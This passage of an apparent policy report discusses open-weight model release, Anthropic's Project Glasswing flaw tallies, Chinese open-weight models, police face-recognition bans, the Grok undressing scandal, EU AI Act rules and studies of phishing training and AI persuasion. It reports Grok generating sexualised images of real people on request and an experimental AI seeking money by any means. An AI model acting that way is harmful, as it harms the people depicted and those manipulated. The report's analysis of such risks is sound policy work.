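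Moonshot's table also illustrates the dispute over marginal risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro added no hacking ability beyond that of DeepSeek's model, which people could already download, but it solved more than twice as many tasks as Moonshot's own model from three months earlier. Every developer could truthfully say that its release made little difference, even as the share of hacking tasks that models available to criminals could solve rose from 33% to 86%.

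### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It did not release the model to the public. On 7 April 2026, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations responsible for important software. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June.

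According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Restriction had therefore kept this level of ability from becoming widely available for only about five months, close to the six that OpenAI gained by holding back GPT-2. The value of such a delay depends on how many flaws people repair before it ends.

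Outsiders can measure only part of that. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
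| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

More than half of the reports, 3,225, went to maintainers without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic has also confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. People have to check each flaw, and they are much slower than the models.

Fixing flaws takes even longer. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by 22 May. They fixed another 532 by 2 November, about three a day. At that pace, the 4,458 reports still open would take almost four years to clear. This estimate is rough, since some reports are wrong and maintainers have had little time to address recent ones, but a five-month delay was plainly too short.

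VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed list, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have published a fix. The larger figure better reflects how much safer the software is. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and that neither number includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. Glasswing's total effect could therefore be much larger than the public tally.

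VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is more persuasive. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic and confirmed six, all of low severity. The other nine await a decision. A project with a few volunteers can lose days checking false alarms that take almost no effort to send.

Well-staffed projects can do better. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier Claude model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox in 2025.

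AI can't yet take over the repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to fix six serious flaws under various conditions. The models rarely closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved, and some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. When Anthropic (2026) expanded its help for defenders in October, it conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough.

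### Chinese models in American companies

By late 2026 the debate in Washington had shifted from whether developers should publish weights to whose weights Americans should use. On 20 November Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best available, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price.

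The chairs compare the models with telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its products, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace them. The chairs expect the models to be harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

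The comparison is only partly right. Airbnb runs its version of Qwen on computers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny. China can stop releasing new models, which it has reportedly considered for the most advanced ones, but it can't switch off those that companies have already downloaded. Open weights are hard to recall, which in this case protects customers. The chairs' better argument is that a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, which is a good reason to keep it away from a power grid.

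*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the chairs' main recommendations: an American programme to build open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and a list of the AI components in each product. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This ban could reduce American dependence on China, but it would not affect criminals, because it covers only those two uses.

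None of these proposals would stop an American developer from publishing weights. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that July encouraged open models. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports. The government's strictest control, the export order of June 2026, applied to models that their developer could switch off, while models that were much harder to recall stayed on sale or free to download.

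### Openness against recall

Supporters of open weights can point out that no company can vet every defender. A small hospital's technician may never qualify for a programme like Glasswing, and a bank may not want to send its private code to an outside company for inspection. Both could use a downloaded model. Independent researchers can also examine open models without relying on the developer's goodwill. Open models limit the power of a few companies to set prices, and of two governments to decide who may use the technology. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries without leading developers to keep open-weight models in reserve.

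The main argument for controlled access is that a developer can publish a harmless model later if it withholds it now, but can't take back a dangerous model after publishing it. Withholding is the kind of reversible choice that Collingridge recommended. Controlled access also lets a developer detect misuse, as Anthropic did in 2025, and repair a safeguard for every customer at once.

For most models, the benefits of open release probably outweigh the small harm each one adds. The argument for delay is much stronger when a model is clearly more dangerous than anything people can already download, because months of restriction then give defenders time they would not otherwise have. But one company's restraint helps only until a competitor catches up. An agreement among the leading developers could last longer, and it would have to include the Chinese ones.

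### Preparation in place of education

User education does little to stop spies and bank robbers, and their victims are usually not using the model. A course on chatbots would not have helped the customers of the South Korean banks, for example.

Education is more useful against careless use. Moonshot's release notes for Kimi K3 warn that the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advise users to set explicit limits on what it may do. A company can follow that advice only if it knows which model its software contains, which is a good argument for the House chairs' list of components, wherever the models come from.

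People who run and repair computer systems have to protect everyone else, which is part of what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. Woodward and Rogoyski find that AI-run attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full attempt by an AI model at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65, but that current models are fairly easy to detect. An organisation with up-to-date software and someone watching its network is therefore much harder to rob, whichever model the attacker has.

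Some of this requires training administrators rather than users, and some of it can be automated. In its tally, Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainers publish a repair, even if few people have installed it. Software that updates itself can protect a hospital even if its only technician has never heard of the flaw.

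## Bans on particular uses of AI: police face recognition and undressing apps

A government that can't recall a downloaded model can still ban particular uses of it. How much a ban sacrifices depends on how valuable the banned use is. Police face recognition can be very valuable. In 2018, Maryland police used it to identify a man who had shot five people dead in a newspaper office and was refusing to cooperate. Police have also jailed innocent people after relying on it. Undressing apps, or "nudifiers", turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, which hardly anyone has a good reason to want.

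Some American governments that banned police face recognition later allowed it again. Few people publicly defend undressing apps, but a ban on them is harder to enforce because many of their operators are anonymous or abroad, whereas police departments are easy to identify and publicly funded.

### What a face match means

Face-recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from other pictures. Investigators usually use a still from a security camera to search a database of mugshots or driving-licence photos, and the software returns the most similar faces. In live face recognition, the software compares people with a watchlist as they walk past a camera.

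Even very accurate software makes mistakes when it searches a large database. A program that matches two different people only once in a million comparisons would produce about ten false matches in a search of 10 million licence photos, and the culprit may not be in the database. The real error rate also depends on the picture and the person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs and found that many wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though the gap was much smaller in the best programs.

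### The American bans

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. The ban did not apply to private companies or federal agencies. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and others followed, and Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Reuters counted about two dozen state and local governments that restricted face recognition between 2019 and 2021.

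The first version of San Francisco's ban was so broad that it covered the iPhones city employees carried, because the phones can be unlocked with a face. The city had to amend the law within months to allow them.

Police did not always comply with the bans. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches since the ban. None produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the city's rules, but the department faced no penalty. Officers in Austin, Texas, which had restricted the software in 2020, received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force. These numbers are small for large cities, so the bans probably reduced use a great deal, although the newspaper could count only searches that left a record.

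New Orleans banned police face recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again in July 2022, when murders were rising. Officers could then use it only for violent crimes, and trained examiners at a state centre ran the searches. Politico examined about a year of records in 2023. Of 15 searches, nine found no match, three produced a wrong match, and the police made one arrest. All but one of the searches were for Black suspects.

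That is a poor result for a tool the city had presented as a response to its murder rate, though 15 searches are too few to judge it by. The police also got around the new rules. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that a private charity with more than 200 face-recognition cameras had been sending officers live alerts for about two years. The alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests, some for non-violent offences. The police chief had suspended the alerts shortly before the article appeared.

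Virginia attached stricter conditions to its reversal. A 2021 law stopped local police from using face recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. A year later the legislature allowed it for a list of purposes, provided the software had scored at least 98% in federal accuracy tests and performed similarly across demographic groups. Police may not use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, but a defendant may use one as evidence of innocence.

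### Detroit's settlement

Detroit kept face recognition but changed the rules for using it. In January 2020 its police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for stealing watches from a shop, which he had not done. Software had matched a blurred image from a security video to an old driving-licence photo of him. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on that video then picked him out of a set of photos. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

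The photo line-up added almost no evidence beyond the software's match. The software had searched for the person who looked most like the thief, so a witness comparing the same faces was likely to choose him too. Police could mistake the witness's choice for independent confirmation.

In 2019, Detroit gave its police officers written advice to treat a face recognition match only as a lead. This did not stop them from arresting Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, after a match and a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant.

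In June 2024 the city settled a lawsuit that Williams had brought with the American Civil Liberties Union. It paid him $300,000 and accepted several conditions, which a court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a match, or because of a match followed by a line-up.
- They may not put someone in a line-up on the strength of a match alone. They need other evidence first.
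- Officers must receive training on the software's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must review its cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The settlement combines education with restriction. The restriction, a ban on arrests without other evidence, probably matters more because supervisors, defence lawyers and judges can check whether police followed it. The training still matters because officers have to understand why a line-up doesn't count as other evidence.

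It is hard to say how well the settlement has worked. Wrongful arrests usually come to light when somebody sues or a reporter investigates, so an absence of new cases in Detroit would be weak evidence of success. The problem was still common elsewhere. In January 2025, The Washington Post counted at least eight Americans wrongfully arrested after a face recognition match. It also found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In several of the eight cases, police could have cleared the suspect by checking an alibi or comparing tattoos.

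### The effect on crime

Two studies by overlapping teams led by Thaddeus Johnson, a criminologist at Georgia State University, show how uncertain the wider effects are. The 2024 study followed 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that homicide and other serious violence fell after police adopted face recognition, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. The 2022 study compared 1,136 cities and found larger racial disparities in arrests where police used the software.

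The results may be compatible, since the 2024 study covered only violent offences. Its design is stronger, because it compared each city with its own past. But a police department that buys face recognition often buys other equipment and changes how it works around the same time, which could explain some of the fall in violence. Neither study tested the effect of a ban. The first bans came just before the pandemic, which changed crime rates everywhere, so their effect on crime would be hard to isolate.

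London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live face recognition in the year to September 2025, after scanning more than 3 million faces. The system gave ten false alerts, a very low error rate per face, and eight of them were for Black people. These figures don't show how many of the suspects the police would have caught anyway, or settle whether they should scan so many people to make fewer than 1,000 arrests.

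### Europe's limits on live scanning

The European Union decided that police generally should not. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited live face recognition by police in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that they survived the revision of July 2026. Police may use live scanning where strictly necessary to:

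- look for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life or safety;
- find a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, they may use it only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in an emergency the police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. If it refuses, they must stop and delete everything they have collected. Nobody may make a decision that harms a person's legal position based only on the system's output, a rule similar to the main one in Detroit. The ban is total in any member state that has not passed its own law allowing some or all of the exceptions.

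The biggest gap in the ban is that it covers only live face recognition. The Act counts a short delay as live, so police can't avoid the ban by adding one, but the ban does not cover a search of last week's recordings. Such searches fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* reports that negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay those rules. Williams and Woodruff were both arrested after searches of recorded images, so the ban would not have applied to either case.

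In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march is a petty offence, far less serious than the crimes for which the EU AI Act allows live face recognition. Whether the Act prohibited the Hungarian system therefore depended largely on how quickly the police compared the pictures.

### The Grok scandal

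The Act's list of banned practices did not originally mention undressing apps. Batista Cabanas (2026) explains in *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* that these apps analyse the outline of a clothed body and draw an invented naked one in its place. They do not reveal anything about the person in the photograph. The apps were a fairly obscure problem until the end of 2025, when users of the social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would do something similar on request. Someone could reply to a woman's photo with an instruction to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly beneath it.

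The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so the number of fake nudes was much smaller. That distinction may matter little to a woman who finds that a stranger has replied to her post with a fake picture of her in a bikini.

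Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, and the Philippines followed. All three restored access by early February, after X promised safeguards. X had limited image generation to paying customers, then announced that it would stop Grok from altering pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested the chatbot afterwards still got sexualised pictures in most of their attempts. The blocks may have led X to act sooner, but regulators in Europe and the United States were also investigating the company.

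### The hand and the tool

Teo, the founder who compared Grok to a knife and wanted only its misusers punished, also warned in The Rakyat Post that a government that blocks a tool to prevent one harm, such as deepfakes, can later widen its idea of harm to include threats to "social harmony". Like Teo, X held users responsible, blaming them for their prompts, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*.

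The knife comparison fits Grok badly. A knife maker has no part in how a buyer uses the knife, but X ran the software on its own computers, received each request, made each picture and published it. X could also stop the practice for everyone by changing one product, while prosecutors would have had to identify thousands of users in many countries, some of them anonymous, after the pictures were already public.

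Rules that apply only after the harm is done depend heavily on the victims. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" fake pornography. That category is broad, and only eight members had manipulated images online at the time. The researchers also found 22 members whose names or portraits appeared on pages that linked to an undressing tool. They object that European law leaves victims to find and report the images, and sets no fixed deadline for removal. The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours.

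Teo's warning about censorship is a better argument, at least against blocking a whole chatbot. The blocks also stopped Malaysians and Indonesians from using Grok to write a letter or check a fact. But instead of imposing a total block or prosecuting individuals, a government could order the company to change the feature or switch it off, which would leave everything else working. The law professor Guido Noto La Diega, quoted in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*, said that EU law already allowed regulators to give X such an order.

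### What the European prohibition covers

EU law had treated deepfakes mainly as breaches of privacy and transparency rules (Euronews, 2026), and lawmakers saw a gap. The European Commission's proposal to simplify the AI Act, published in November 2025, before the scandal, did not address it. National governments and the Parliament each added a ban in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

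The Parliament approved the final package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The abstentions are weak evidence about support for the ban, because the same package postponed several of the Act's other rules and weakened companies' duty to teach their staff about AI. The package became Regulation 2026/1744, and the ban applied from 2 December 2026.

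The regulation prohibits AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for police work and safety testing. The rule on live face recognition forbids only its use, but these bans also forbid companies to put the system on the market. The market ban is reasonable because an undressing app has so little legitimate use that its Value Ratio is extremely high.

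Millions of people use general image models to make harmless pictures. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which explain how to read the law, the law should not stop companies from developing the ability to generate images. The rule therefore treats general models differently from purpose-built products.

| Who | What is illegal | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
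| Provider of a product built to make intimate images | Offering it for images made without consent | Offering it with a reliable way to collect and prove the depicted person's consent |
| Provider of a general image model | Offering a model that can readily make such images and lacks adequate safeguards | Offering a model with adequate safeguards and correcting misuse that comes to light |
| Business or public body using either | Using it in order to make such images without consent | Using a badly guarded model for something else, or making such an image by accident |

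The provider of a general model breaks the law only if prohibited images are a foreseeable and repeatable result that needs no significant technical modification, and the safeguards are inadequate. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A single user who gets past a good filter does not make the model illegal, but the provider has to respond once it learns of the problem.

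This standard should tighten as filters improve, without a new law. But a provider can't know exactly how unlikely counts as "sufficiently" unlikely, and the Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are still open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. The Act's exemption for much free and open-source software does not extend to its prohibitions, so developers of open-weight models need safeguards too. According to the recitals, what a developer can reasonably do to correct misuse depends on how it released the model. If someone else substantially modifies an open model to undress people, the original developer has a good defence, and responsibility falls on whoever offers the modified version. Shultz and colleagues want enforcement of the ban to explicitly cover misuse of open-weight models.

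The definition of the prohibited images is deliberately narrow. It excludes cartoons, pictures of people who don't exist, medical simulations made with the patient's consent, and edits that merely brighten an existing nude. It also excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible. Many of the Grok pictures that led to the ban showed women in bikinis, so the ban would not cover them, although privacy or other laws might. The narrow wording partly addresses Teo's worry about an expanding definition of harm.

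Private users are mostly outside the rule as well. The ban on use applies to "deployers", and the Act's definition of that term excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, although Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that anyone who uses an app for this purpose is covered. A teenager who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photo probably doesn't break the AI Act. The Act deals mainly with the apps themselves, which leaves such users to criminal law. A 2024 directive requires member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to publish such fakes when this is likely to cause serious harm.

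### The first days of enforcement

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. The only site that had apparently gone offline was governed by Estonian law, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). That fits the idea that a ban works best on operators whom a European court can reach, but one site is too few to show a pattern.

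The sites' main precaution was to ask users to confirm, with a checkbox or a pop-up, that they had consent. This is the kind of warning notice that Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticise. It also relies on the wrong person, because the user who uploads a picture confirms the consent that the law requires from the person in it.

Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a nonexistent person, to avoid undressing a real one. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began processing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test can't prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects only identifiable people and a site could in theory treat a real face differently. Mantzarlis therefore suggests giving investigators legal protection to test sites with photos donated by volunteers.

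Investigations take time, so a site that is still online on the first day doesn't show that the ban has failed. But some governments were plainly unprepared. A week earlier, Austria's Green party said in a press release that three member states still lacked the legal basis to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026). Austria had not named a responsible authority, although the deadline had passed in August 2025. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months before.

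The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That should worry X or Google much more than it worries an anonymous operator outside Europe, so regulators have turned to the companies such operators depend on. On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep undressing apps from spreading.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* calls app stores "often the main way" people get these apps. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation against online abuse, found no apps made specifically for undressing people in either store, but immediately found undressing websites through Google. In January 2026, however, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found dozens of apps in both stores that could undress people. Both findings could be correct if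 the apps' makers had learned to advertise them as ordinary photo editors. A store that blocks only apps with obvious names would then miss most of them.

Mantzarlis found that the websites still relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google to operate, that at least two sent photos to a model labelled as Alibaba's Qwen, and that Meta was carrying advertisements for the company behind one of them. Shultz and colleagues propose that app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars be legally required to check whom they serve. They also want search engines to remove every result for a site that the authorities have seized, because 26 members of the Parliament still appeared in search results for such sites.

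Payments are probably the most promising of these chokepoints, as they were for online gambling. Operators of undressing sites need to collect payments, and they can replace a blocked web address more easily than they can replace a card company. Some customers will pay in cryptocurrency instead, and others will run a free model on their own computers. But most people who want a fake nude of somebody they know are not programmers, and many would give up if the easy-to-use websites disappeared.

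## Teaching adults about AI and online deception

The regulation that banned undressing apps in Europe also weakened the AI Act's general duty to educate. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required organisations that supply or use AI systems to work on their staff's AI literacy, the knowledge and skill to use such systems and judge their outputs sensibly. Whether the weaker wording matters depends largely on how well workplace training works. The best evidence, from older training in recognising deceptive emails, is discouraging.

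### A legal duty to teach

The original article required organisations to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The version in force since 27 July 2026, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and specifies that they need not guarantee any individual a particular level. Both versions cover staff and anyone else who operates AI on the organisation's behalf. Both require the organisation to consider what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, so a hospital should teach a radiologist and a receptionist different things.

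The European Commission had wanted to relieve organisations of the duty altogether. The Council, which represents national governments, largely agreed, but the Parliament did not. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard compared their positions before the final negotiations.

| Version | What organisations must do | What the Commission and governments must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act, from February 2025 | Try to ensure that staff have a sufficient level | Nothing under this article |
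| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Nothing under this article | Encourage organisations to teach their staff |
| Council's position, 13 March 2026 | Nothing under this article, but other training duties for high-risk systems remain | Encourage organisations to teach their staff |
| Parliament's position, 26 March 2026 | Help staff to improve | Support organisations and promote AI literacy in society |
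| Final version, from 27 July 2026 | Support the development of staff literacy, with no guaranteed level | Support organisations and publish practical examples |

The negotiators' draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives three reasons for the change: a single strict rule did not suit every kind of organisation, it burdened small companies in particular, and AI literacy should be a priority whether or not the law threatens a penalty. According to a European Union briefing for members of the Parliament, the Commission estimated that changing the duty would save businesses €222.75 million a year. It expected the whole package to save up to €429.5 million, so this change accounted for more than half of that maximum. Telecommunications companies supported the change.

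The estimate assumed that organisations would no longer have the duty, so the final version will probably save less. The Commission also did no separate impact assessment, saying its amendments were technical. It therefore estimated what training costs businesses without a comparable study of what they and the public gain from it.

Europe's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), wanted organisations to keep the duty to teach their staff and said any new task for governments should "complement, not replace" it. Consumer and doctors' organisations also objected to the change, and the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2026) proposed deleting it. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Estonia proposed a compromise in which governments could help organisations, especially small companies,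 with this teaching instead of taking it over. The Parliament adopted a similar position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*), and the final law is close to it.

Keeping the duty with organisations makes sense, because an employer knows which systems its staff use and which mistakes would be expensive. But the two wordings differ less than the dispute suggests, because even the original article, with its phrase "to their best extent", did not demand success. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises that organisations now comply by documenting training and awareness programmes, and don't have to certify anyone's competence. An employer can document training without finding out whether its staff make fewer mistakes. AI Campus, a German platform, welcomed the survival of the duty in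 *EU AI Act* (2026), but it has an interest in the matter because it offers courses for meeting the duty.

Organisations that use high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, have a stricter duty to give the work to trained and competent people. The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so the weaker duty is the main one for now.

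### The phishing trial

Phishing training is a useful test of compulsory lessons because large organisations have given it for years and researchers can count how many people click on a deceptive link. US health authorities recommend that medium and large healthcare organisations train staff in general security every year and send them simulated phishing emails every month.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. In 2023 the centre sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. Employees failed a simulation if they clicked the link in the email.

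The employees also took a yearly online security course, with videos and quizzes, at different times of year. If the course worked but its effect wore off, those who had taken it recently should have clicked less often. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken the course and how often they clicked. Because everyone had to take the course, this comparison can't rule out a benefit that stays constant all year. But that is unlikely, because earlier studies found that what people learn from such courses fades within one to five months.

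The centre tested another method, embedded training, more rigorously. Anyone who clicks on a simulated phishing link immediately gets a lesson about the mistake. The centre assigned employees at random to one of five groups for the whole study:

- The control group saw only an error page, with no mention of phishing.
- Two groups saw a page of advice to read, either general or about the email that had fooled them.
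- Two groups got an interactive exercise with questions and answers, again either general or about that email.

On average, the trained groups' failure rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, a statistically significant but small difference. If 100 of every 1,000 untrained people clicked on an email, about 83 of every 1,000 trained people would.

The choice of email mattered far more. Some emails fooled 1–2% of recipients and others more than 30%. A company that sends a hard simulation in January and an easy one in June will see its failure rate fall even if nobody has learned anything. Many companies judge their training in roughly this way, without comparing the results to an untrained group.

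Embedded training reaches few people at a time because only those who click receive the lesson. In a typical simulation, about 10% of recipients clicked. Those who didn't could still be vulnerable, since more than half of all employees clicked at least once during the study. Most people who reached a lesson ignored it. Over half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than 24%.

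### The people who finished

Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later simulation, but this doesn't show that the lessons caused the difference. The medical centre randomly chose who would be offered an interactive lesson, but it couldn't control who finished one, so the employees who finished may already have been more careful.

If conscientious employees click on 8% of phishing emails and hurried ones on 10%, and only the conscientious ones finish the lesson, those who finish will click 20% less often than those who don't, even if the lesson teaches nothing. Ho and colleagues say it is an open question whether the 19% difference reflects this kind of selection or would also appear among other employees if they were persuaded to complete the lessons.

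Some evidence suggests the exercises helped. Employees who completed pages of advice did no better afterwards, and those who completed more of them were more likely to click. If completing a lesson only showed that someone was careful, these employees should have done better too. But completing an interactive exercise takes more effort than scrolling down a page, so the people who did it may have been more careful. Employees also had to click on several links to complete several lessons, which could make the pages of advice look less effective than they were.

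Even if the whole 19% were due to the lesson, it would reduce a 10% failure rate only to about 8%.

### Why earlier studies were more encouraging

Laboratory studies mostly found that training helped people tell phishing emails from real ones. But participants in a laboratory know they are being tested, so they may look at emails more carefully than a nurse at work who is thinking about patients. Some studies inside companies also reported that employees failed fewer phishing tests over time, but these studies had no untrained group for comparison, so the improvement could have come from easier test emails rather than learning.

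The larger randomised experiments in workplaces have been less favourable to training. In one, described by Ho and colleagues, Daniele Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and found that those who received embedded training failed phishing tests more often than those who received none. In a smaller study, Lain and colleagues found that training helped slightly, but emails that merely warned of the consequences of failing again worked just as well, so the benefit may come from the reminder rather than the content of the training.

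The evidence on training is mixed. A study of 7,089 South Korean organisations found fewer security incidents where staff spent more time on training, although organisations that pay for more training probably also pay for better software. The San Diego experiment tested the kind of training that companies commonly buy, so it can't show that a much better course would fail.

### A tutorial in which people play the model

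One possible improvement is to teach people how a deceptive tool works and let them practise. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a tutorial in which adults play the part of a language model in training. Participants first predict the next word in a text, then imitate sample answers, and finally choose which of two acceptable replies would earn a higher reward. After each choice, they see their score change and read a short explanation. The tutorial also includes examples of manipulation and has participants produce persuasive messages about losing weight.

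The researchers recruited American adults online and analysed data from 274. They randomly assigned 141 to the tutorial and 133 to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then interacted with an AI system in one of three situations. It asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause by any means it could, or recommended a hotel while highlighting certain hotels as "Featured". The researchers counted participants as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose the promoted hotel.

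The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial than after the video (odds ratio 0.58, p = .045). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 42% drop in the odds means a smaller drop in the share of people persuaded. If the AI persuaded half of the people who watched the video, an odds ratio of 0.58 would mean that it persuaded about 37% of those who took the tutorial, a worthwhile reduction of roughly a quarter.

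The size of the effect is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, and a ratio of 1 would mean no effect. In the same example, the AI might have persuaded from 25% to just under 50% of those who took the tutorial. If the tutorial made no difference, a result at least this strong would still turn up about 4.5% of the time. This p-value is just below the customary limit of 5%.

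Participants encountered the persuasive AI in the same session as the tutorial. Knowledge of phishing can fade within a month, so this experiment is weak evidence about how someone would respond to a fraudster months later. It also can't show which part of the tutorial worked. People may have resisted because they understood language models better, or because they had just practised writing persuasive messages.

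Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal and the hotel booking, which the researchers classed as ethical. A lesson that makes people turn down honest requests does harm, just as a filter does when it blocks legitimate emails. The charity loses a donation even though nobody restricted anything, and a fair estimate of the lesson's Misuse-Use Tradeoff would include that harm.

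Some results suggest that the tutorial did more than make people suspicious. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had taken the tutorial gave more on average to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the AI that had no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). They also rated the hotel assistant as more truthful and spent about a third longer with it. But the payment averages exclude everyone who refused, and the tutorial affected who refused, so they compare different kinds of people. A larger study is needed to test whether training reduces bad payments more than good ones.

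### Labels and disclaimers

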